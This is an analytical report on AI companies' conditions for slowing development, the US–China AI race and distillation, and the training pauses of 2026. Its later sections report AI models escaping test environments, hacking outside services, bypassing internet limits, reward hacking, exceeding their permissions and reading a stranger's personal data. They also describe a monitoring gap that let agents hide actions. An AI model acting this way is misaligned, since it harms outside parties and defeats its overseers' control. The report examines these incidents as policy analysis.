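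Pachocki wants an industry standard with a first limit and a concrete milestone that companies must reach before going beyond it. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, tools that check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The proposal is a stopping condition in form, but it lacks important details. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that Pachocki does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. He also doesn't give a number for the limit.

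Perplexity also misses large gains in capability. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years separate them. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much beyond GPT-4's score, they could have made most of the progress of the next three years without breaking the agreement. A company at the limit could put its effort into the later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure.

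Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Each company tests on its own data and divides text into tokens in its own way, and longer tokens are harder to predict. OpenAI's figures come from private code, so outsiders can't check them. An independent body could avoid much of this problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text and scoring them per character, but the companies would have to give it access.

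Pachocki admits most of these problems. He also says OpenAI hesitated to publish the figures because they show competitors more clearly where it stands. A company only pretending to be cautious would have had little reason to release them.

### The Altman–Brockman statement

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

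The first of the statement's two conditions is a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could rise as confidence in safety grows. The limit would apply even to a well-behaved AI, because people might be unable to control a system vastly beyond their understanding. This goes further than Amodei, who wants time to make AI safe but does not propose a limit on how intelligent a safe AI may be.

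The second condition would require developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI considers perplexity, combined with other tests, the most promising basis for these thresholds, and that it wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future by building it, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to say the same.

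That last promise resembles Amodei's parenthetical remark. It concerns safety and does not depend on rivals, and the company that makes it decides whether the condition is met.

| Statement | What must be observed | Who judges | Must rivals act first? | What would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A careful project is close to building AGI before OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes, one must get ahead | OpenAI's competition with that project |
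| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Companies, and later governments, agree on limits | Companies and governments, with outside evaluators | Yes, after the first step | Progress faster than the limits, but not training |
| Altman at the UN, September 2026 | Nobody can make a strong case that a system will stay under control | Unclear | No | Training of that system |
| Pachocki, 22 November 2026 | Models reach an agreed limit before monitoring is good enough | Undecided | Yes, they must agree on the limit | Development beyond the limit |
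| Amodei's parenthesis, 30 November 2026 | Anthropic no longer believes safe AI is possible | Anthropic | No | Anthropic's work |
| Altman and Brockman's thresholds, 30 November 2026 | A developer cannot show adequate safeguards | Undecided | Yes, they must share the standard | Progress past the threshold |
| Altman and Brockman's promise, 30 November 2026 | Superintelligence would mean giving up human control | OpenAI | No | OpenAI's work on superintelligence |

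The conditions that do not require rivals to act are the vaguest about what evidence would satisfy them. Pachocki's proposal is the most exact about what to measure, but it depends on the whole industry agreeing.

### Has anyone stated Rotblat's condition?

OpenAI's Charter comes closest to Rotblat's case, but under it OpenAI would stop because a good rival was winning. None of the statements in the table covers a bad rival dropping out, which is why Rotblat stopped.

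Amodei cites authoritarian states as a reason to keep building, and he argues that the United States can take part in coordinated pacing without losing its lead. This may suggest a condition for slowing down, since it follows that a bigger lead leaves more room to do so. Alberto draws this conclusion in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writing that the West can safely follow Amodei's plan because China is too far behind. Amodei himself does not say how large a lead would be enough, or what Anthropic would do if it had one.

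In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks what leading in AI means: on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. Without answers, nobody can tell whether the threat has receded. A six-month Chinese lag could count as a comfortable margin or an emergency, depending on who is speaking.

AI leaders want AI for its benefits as well as to stay ahead of rivals, which is a legitimate reason not to adopt Rotblat's condition unchanged. But if a rival stopped being a threat, they would lose most of their case for hurrying. A company that cites China as a reason for its speed could at least say how much it would slow down if China fell two years behind.

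### Why the conditions are vague

In July Altman said that the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down that would not shut out smaller competitors or look like collusion between the leading laboratories. Competition law is an obstacle because rivals who agree to delay their products usually break it, and Amodei says that some kinds of coordination will therefore need government support. But the law does not prevent a single company from announcing its own condition, and OpenAI could, without consulting anyone, publish the perplexity score at which it would stop.

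Another reason is that nobody knows how to measure what they want to limit. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that the frontier can't be measured, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks no one knows what pacing means in practice, and warns that if nobody works out the mechanisms now, policymakers will adopt a flawed one later. Altman called his November proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

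That is an honest description, but Altman's proposal doesn't specify a threshold or a length of time. The 2023 open letter, which he criticised for lacking nuance, set the threshold at GPT-4 and the length at six months.

Amodei also thinks a pause would have been useless in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, he says, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for deciding what to do with a pause before taking one. It also suggests a useful kind of condition, in which a company could name the safety problem it needs to solve and stop until it has solved it, as Pachocki proposes in outline.

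Critics suspect that the companies benefit from vague conditions. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says that all of Amodei's proposals look roughly like good ideas but fail when examined in detail. He also observes that Amodei's concern did not lead him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect established companies, because only they could afford to comply. Both objections are reasons to let someone outside the industry set the conditions, but neither shows that slowing down is wrong.

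### When every rival has to agree

If a company will slow down only when all its rivals do, the least willing rival can block the slowdown. Suppose there are five rivals, each 80% likely to agree. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In reality the companies influence one another, so one company's agreement may persuade the rest, but a single refusal can also discourage them.

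Some of the parties needed for a slowdown rejected it within days of Amodei's September essay, including Zuckerberg and President Trump, who said that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI also changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One careless rival could therefore prevent a joint slowdown and also lead a more careful company to lower its standards.

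Amodei's answer to unwilling companies is to make pacing a legal requirement. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he says regulation is the most effective method because it covers those who would not cooperate voluntarily. No American company could then block pacing by refusing to take part, but regulation would not bind China, and it needs a government that wants to regulate.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled a two-player race, which helps explain when a rival would agree to pause. In The New Indian Express' account, each side may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, and better verification could then help. Or the leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. In the newspaper's view, Amodei assumes the second situation and tries to deal with it by restricting China's supply of chips. But in the model, the follower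 stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, rather than when it has fewer chips. If that is right, evidence that AI is dangerous may do more than export controls to bring China into an agreement.

Verification would be difficult in either case. The same article notes that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect, but left out underground tests, which they could not. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where it is answering users' questions.

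A company could make its condition easier to meet by requiring agreement only from rivals close enough to overtake it. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and the others will struggle to catch up, so an agreement between those two might be enough to start with. On 30 November, their leaders published calls for limits within hours of each other. But according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), Amodei wanted legislation, while OpenAI's statement did not mention government intervention.

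## Has the case for keeping frontier AI out of worse hands grown stronger since 2023?

When American AI leaders warn today about AI falling into worse hands, they usually mean China's. The simple model requires p × d × L to exceed c. Here, p is the chance that China reaches the most powerful AI first, d is the chance that American work prevents the resulting harm, L is the extra harm if China wins, and c is the expected harm of the American work itself. Nobody can put exact figures on these terms, but there is much more evidence about them now than in 2023.

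The threat from China gives one company less reason to continue than it gives the American industry as a whole. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of the Chinese laboratories, so Anthropic would have to argue that frontier AI would be in worse hands with its American rivals too. The threat from China matters most as a reason to continue if the leading American companies all slow down together, as Amodei proposes.

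### How close is China?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. By this measure, the leading model has been American since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven. Most other estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks alone. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a range of three to six months.

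All these estimates depend on when companies release their models. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8 on Epoch's index. In July Alibaba released a Qwen model that scored 145.3, so China seemed to have almost matched o3 in about three months. But Alibaba's September flagship and DeepSeek's December flagship also scored below o3, which was more than seven months old by December. The margins of error are several points wide, so even the order of these models is uncertain.

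In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two measures of the gap. Most published estimates give the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present ability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. Someone deciding whether to slow down needs to know the forward-looking gap, which has to be forecast.

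Release dates probably make the American lead look smaller than it is. ChinaTalk argued in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It added two months to the gap to account for this, bringing the average to about nine months, but the two months are one writer's guess.

Opinions about the gap between American and Chinese AI change faster than the gap itself. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Four months later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might soon trail by up to nine months. An American company that had promised to slow down once its lead was safe could have used these reports to justify racing in July and slowing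 down in November.

### Chips and export controls

The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. This is largely because export controls keep China from buying the best chip-making machines and the fast memory that AI chips need. But American laboratories have only about 16 times as much to use as Chinese ones, because Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, smuggle others and rent many more in foreign data centres. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data to rented chips there over the internet could have taken months.

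RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains how China can be short of chips and still produce competitive models. Export controls make computing power scarcer and more expensive across an industry, but they can't easily stop one company from gathering enough chips for one training run, so an impressive Chinese model is poor evidence that the controls have failed.

The American government has now tried to close the rental route. A rule of 16 November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* notes an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. Enforcement can work. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell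 by about 80%.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks China's engineers, electricity and data would not matter much during a slowdown, though people who expect China to overtake the United States often point to them. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that power is useless for AI without chips. Chinese companies train their models largely on the same internet text as everyone else, most of it Western.

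China has become a serious follower since 2023. If every American company stopped for several years, China would probably take the lead, and that is more likely now than it was in 2023. But there is little sign that China could overtake American companies that kept going, or even ones that slowed down a little.

### Does leading keep the technology from China?

A lead in AI keeps the technology from a rival only if the rival can't copy it. The best-known way to copy a model is distillation, which Toner (2026) described in testimony to a Senate committee. A company puts questions to another company's model and uses the answers to train its own. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. By September Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages, collected by five Chinese firms in five months.

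Distillation works because a model needs much less computing power to learn from worked answers than to find them. American companies use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and learns from what succeeds. A model trained on the results can skip most of this trial and error. In one experiment that Hindustan Times describes, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

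The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how much China gains from distillation. ChinaTalk sets out the reasoning, which has four steps:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how AI has improved with computing power in the past, an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months.
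3. Evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments suggests that distillation wins back about six and a half months.
4. That leaves a lead of about six and a half months, close to the gap that Epoch and others observe.

80,000 Hours likens the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. A factor of 16 in computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, 13 months works out to about three and a quarter months per doubling. Six and a half months is then two doublings, or a factor of four.

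The match in the last step is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that distillation makes up the difference. The gap would look the same if Chinese engineers got more out of each chip. ChinaTalk doubts this explanation, since laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and should find efficient methods sooner, and they also learn of their rivals' discoveries.

Several specialists think people exaggerate the importance of distillation. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that it gives a model a good start in learning to reason, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Chan told a congressional committee that it can improve a model only to a limited extent. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what the three companies in Anthropic's first report had used Claude for, and found the likely effect very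 mixed. None of these sources quantifies the effect. IFP does, but according to ChinaTalk it had little evidence.

Followers have other ways to benefit from a leader. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where riders save energy by following close behind another. Chinese companies can buy last season's training data at a fraction of the price, read about methods that someone else has paid to test, or steal secrets. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to help others do it. In an example from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* that involved no distillation, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published little about how it worked.

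American companies have started to block distillation, partly by hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic thinks its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. The measures may cost it 5–7% of its revenue, which suggests it takes the threat seriously, though they also protect its products from cheap copies. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and when a model writes software, the customer can still see each action it takes. Chinese companies seem to have copied coding ability the most, and an AI would need that skill to help build its own successor.

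Most Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models. Once a Chinese company matches an American model, that model's abilities are available to criminals and small states as well as to the Chinese government. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

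In 2023 an American leader could still hope that building powerful AI first would keep it from others. The record since then suggests that being first delays others by about half a year, and that some of the leader's discoveries help them. That delay could be valuable if people used it to fix the software flaws that a new model can find. But delaying others is a weaker justification than keeping powerful AI out of worse hands, so d has fallen.

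### Would an American slowdown give China the lead?

In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei says that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. This assumes that China would continue at the same speed. But tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, point out that only some of China's AI capability is its own. The rest comes from the United States and would grow more slowly if American companies slowed down.

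If American progress stopped completely, China would catch up in about seven months on the budget view. If IFP is right, Chinese companies would have needed about 13 months if they had had nothing to copy. The true figure is probably in between, because they would start with what they had already copied.

ChinaTalk considers two milder possibilities. In one, American companies accept limits on their computing power or on using AI to automate AI research. They would lose less ground than one might expect, because each step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last. The table applies IFP's figures to different limits, assuming that every doubling of computing power is worth the same and that copying always recovers half of the lead.

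| American advantage in computing power | Lead without copying | Lead with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 2 times | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |

On these assumptions, American companies could give up half their computing power and keep three-quarters of their lead. The calculation fails if the chips they give up go to China, or if Chinese chip production grows quickly.

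In ChinaTalk's second case, companies build at the same speed but test each new model for six more months before releasing it. Chinese companies would then wait six months longer to learn from each model, so the balance may hardly change. ChinaTalk admits that this is not pacing, because capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before. Testers would still get more time with each model.

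If the critics of IFP are right and most Chinese progress is home-grown, a slowdown would shrink the American lead more than ChinaTalk expects. A lead of a few months may also matter more than it used to, if AI speeds up AI research and the leader gets further ahead each month. And a rival that had stolen a model would not need to follow behind the leader at all. These objections are serious, but they mostly concern long or complete halts. ChinaTalk concludes only that slowing down would shrink the American lead without necessarily eliminating it, so the United States could begin without a deal with China.

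Perhaps no lead would feel large enough to allow a slowdown. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down, none had a clear answer. Anthropic argued in its 2026 paper that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12–24 months. IFP estimates that the lead would be 13 months without distillation, which falls within that range. If the current crackdown succeeds, American companies will soon have the lead that Anthropic asked for, and it will be easier to tell whether they wanted it in order to slow down.

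### How much worse would Chinese control be?

L depends first on what China wants. The evidence suggests its government cares at least as much about using AI throughout the economy as about building the most powerful system. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a strategy of cheap, open models that spread quickly, gather data from industry and set technical standards abroad. On this account, the United States could keep a narrow lead in ability and still lose most of the world's users.

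China's treatment of American chips supports the same conclusion. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that thought it was months from a decisive victory in AI would hardly have turned away the chips it needed. Ellsberg reasoned similarly from the small number of Soviet missiles in 1961.

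But some Chinese companies are trying to reach the frontier. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Z.ai co-founder Jie Tang promised a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's powerful Claude Mythos model by the end of 2026. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Fortune that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to shift the technological balance of power (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Beijing may not be racing for AGI now, but it could change its mind much faster than the United States could rebuild a lead.

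The strongest reason to think L is large is that AI working exactly as intended could let an authoritarian government watch its citizens more closely and need fewer people willing to carry out its orders. Military use is another worry, and *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) shows that Chinese researchers have already written about applying copied models to military purposes. China's lack of elections and independent courts is a better reason to consider it the worse owner, since the American armed forces want AI too and military interest alone doesn't set China apart.

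But L is the difference between two owners, so American conduct affects it as much as Chinese conduct does. On 14 September 2026 President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, China's foreign ministry called the American debate about AI risk "fear-mongering". Washington's alarm at Mythos did lead to what ChinaTalk describes as an informal licensing system for the strongest models, but a system that depends on the president's judgment offers less protection than one that depends on law.

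American chip policy is another reason to doubt that everyone who cites the race fears losing it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said "every month counts", but he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. The New York Times found that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped policy. Sacks says ethics officials approved. According to Head Topics, Trump has suggested China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, when better ones exist.

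People in countries outside the race may not find either owner reassuring. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few laboratories in one country decide how fast the technology advances (The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*). Someone in Toronto or Nairobi might well prefer American control and still think the difference too small to justify putting their life at risk.

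None of this clearly makes L larger or smaller than in 2023. Chinese control of powerful AI would probably be worse than American control, but American control looks less safe than its supporters assumed.

### When nobody is in control

The argument about worse hands works for misuse and much less well for loss of control. Who controls a powerful AI matters a great deal if people can direct it, but the owner's politics hardly matter if the system won't carry out the owner's wishes.

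A more careful owner would still be less likely to lose control of the AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of losing control is 10% for an American company and 12% for a Chinese one. The American company would then lower the risk by two percentage points by winning the race. If both sides waited until someone found a way to cut the risk to 2%, they would lower it by eight or ten points, depending on which company would have won. The faster each company has to go to win, the smaller the advantage of having a more careful owner.

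Xi and Trump both have reason to fear an AI escaping human control, because neither the Communist Party nor the White House could direct it. Loss of control is therefore a better subject for negotiation than chips.

### The danger of the work itself

In 2023 most warnings about frontier AI were forecasts. Models then could write persuasively and make things up, but could do little without a person directing them. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had admitted that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, as Sebastian Mallaby recounted on CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. The Hugging Face attack showed that such systems could also harm outsiders.

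Since 2023, c has very likely risen, because the models are far more capable, they act for longer without supervision, and the companies use them to build their successors. The events of 2026 don't prove that the work became more dangerous that year, since an incident can raise our estimate of a danger that was already there, and it can teach engineers how to prevent the next one.

Drafting raises c as well. If Chinese companies learn from each American advance, part of the danger of a new American model is that companies with weaker safeguards will build similar ones. Proponents of the race argument usually cite those later models as a reason to hurry, even though some of them would exist only because American companies hurried.

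### The US–China talks

Anyone who races because of China should ask whether a deal is possible. In mid-September 2026 the prospects looked poor. The US and Chinese governments had both dismissed a slowdown, and the analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune that any agreement was a long way off because the two sides did not yet agree even on which models to test or how.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House did announce a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The two governments also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and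 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

The new American chip rule came six days later, and China threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that AI must not act autonomously in major military operations (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xinhua's account, as Rediff quotes it, mentions human control in general but not that promise.

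The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in Shenzhen. Nothing the two sides have announced limits how fast either can improve its models, and it is unclear how either would verify the promise about military decisions. But a warning channel, which did not exist in 2023, could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and shared testing methods would help with any later limit. Leaders who say agreement with China is impossible now have less excuse for not trying to reach one.

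The chip rule complicates the talks. Amodei wants to negotiate with China and tighten export controls at the same time. There is a case for doing both, since a larger lead makes it safer for Americans to slow down first. But each new restriction strengthens the suspicion in China that calls for a slowdown are meant to preserve the American lead.

### The overall case

The table gives a verdict on each term, with the main disagreements behind it.

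| Term | Change since 2023 | Disagreement about facts | Disagreement about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Higher if all American companies stopped, still low if they only slowed | How fast China could progress with nothing new to copy | How small a chance of Chinese leadership is worth guarding against |
| d | Lower | How much Chinese progress comes from drafting | Whether a delay of a few months is worth serious danger |
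| L | No clear change | What Beijing and Washington would do with powerful AI | How bad lasting dictatorship is compared with extinction |
| c | Higher | How likely people are to lose control of AI | Who may accept that risk for everyone else |

The case against the United States abandoning AI to China is about as strong as it was in 2023, and perhaps a little stronger. The case for going as fast as possible is weaker, because it depends on how much slowing down would change each term, not on the term's total size. Suppose a slowdown would raise p from 10% to 14%, with d at 0.5 and L at 100. This would add 0.04 × 0.5 × 100 = 2 units of expected harm from China. If the slowdown also cut c from 10 to 6, a reduction of 4 units, it would be worth doing, even for someone who thought that stopping altogether would be a disaster. Amodei makes a similar point without the numbers when he says that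 slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

Someone who accepts all these facts may still want to race if they think permanent dictatorship is nearly as bad as extinction, because even a small rise in p would then be alarming. Measuring Chinese models won't settle that judgment, but the crackdown on distillation should help settle one of the factual disputes. If IFP is right and the crackdown holds, Chinese models should fall towards a year behind during 2027. If they stay about seven months behind, the estimate's critics will look right, and a slowdown will look riskier than ChinaTalk thinks. The new chip rule will make the result harder to interpret, because it took effect at about the same time as the crackdown.

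## What did AI companies do when they paused in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed parts of their work several times in 2026. Most of these pauses lasted a few weeks, and none stopped all of a company's work. In every case in the table, the company itself decided to pause and kept control over when to resume.

| When | Company | Trigger | What stopped | What could continue | Condition for resuming |
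|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | Danger of misuse | General release of Mythos | Releases of other models | Not reported |
| April, about a month | Anthropic | Faulty training tasks | Changes to reinforcement learning environments | Testing and repairs | New checks on every repaired environment |
| From July | OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Other research | A review of each kind of work |
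| Two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI | The same attack, and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | As above | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | New safety and security requirements |
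| Summer, several weeks | Anthropic | Claude's intrusions into real systems | Outside hacking tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Other reinforcement learning | New monitoring, and manual review of some environments |
| By 15 September | Meta | Safety and security concerns | Launch of a Muse model | Not reported | Not reported |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI | A model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Gap closed, and further security tests |
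| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | A model exceeded its authority in tests | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not reported | Not reported |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Inadequate misuse filters | General release of some newer models | Sale of existing models | Better filters |
| November–January | Anthropic | Wish for better security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | Sale of existing models | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

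Mark Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay in mid-September, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Google, xAI and the leading Chinese companies do not seem to have announced a comparable pause.

### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July and also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped the research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

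On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen the isolation of its research systems and to monitor more of its training. The added monitoring continues long after the two weeks, and OpenAI estimates that it uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

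OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Four days after restarting it, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level and said it would release the model soon, arguing that its safeguards had improved enough. In one test, models faced very hard hacking tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, although OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models.

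Astra's successor seems to have done worse. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do.

### The September pause

On 20 September a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that model's training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's two conditions for resuming. The company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved.

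OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. The company said it had made the necessary fixes and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days run from the incident, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause afterwards, so the wider pause may have been shorter.

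This was the clearest rule for stopping and resuming that either company applied in 2026, because OpenAI published it during the pause and both conditions concerned specific work. But OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them. On 22 October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

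The September incident also showed that a company can struggle to stop quickly. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert was one of those, the response took about five times as long as it should have.

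### Anthropic's spring and summer

Anthropic had started finding problems in its training months before the July incidents. In February, its Mythos Preview model began writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. This was a sign of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task properly. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version of the model (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

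By April Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to them for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of those in use, and returned the faulty ones to use only after fixing them. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic does not say what the criteria were.

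This effort missed the evaluations that outside companies ran for Anthropic. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests, because a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes one case from the company's later share-offering filing. While working on an impossible task, an early version of a model found a stored password, used it to take control of an outside organisation's system, and then read someone's personal data. Anthropic has since admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour.

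Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside testers, and briefly paused its own tests. Pausing tests may prevent accidents, but it does not slow the models' improvement, and it leaves the company knowing less about what they can do. Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning, which probably mattered more. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* also distinguishes between pausing tests and pausing training, and judges Anthropic's training pause smaller than OpenAI's.

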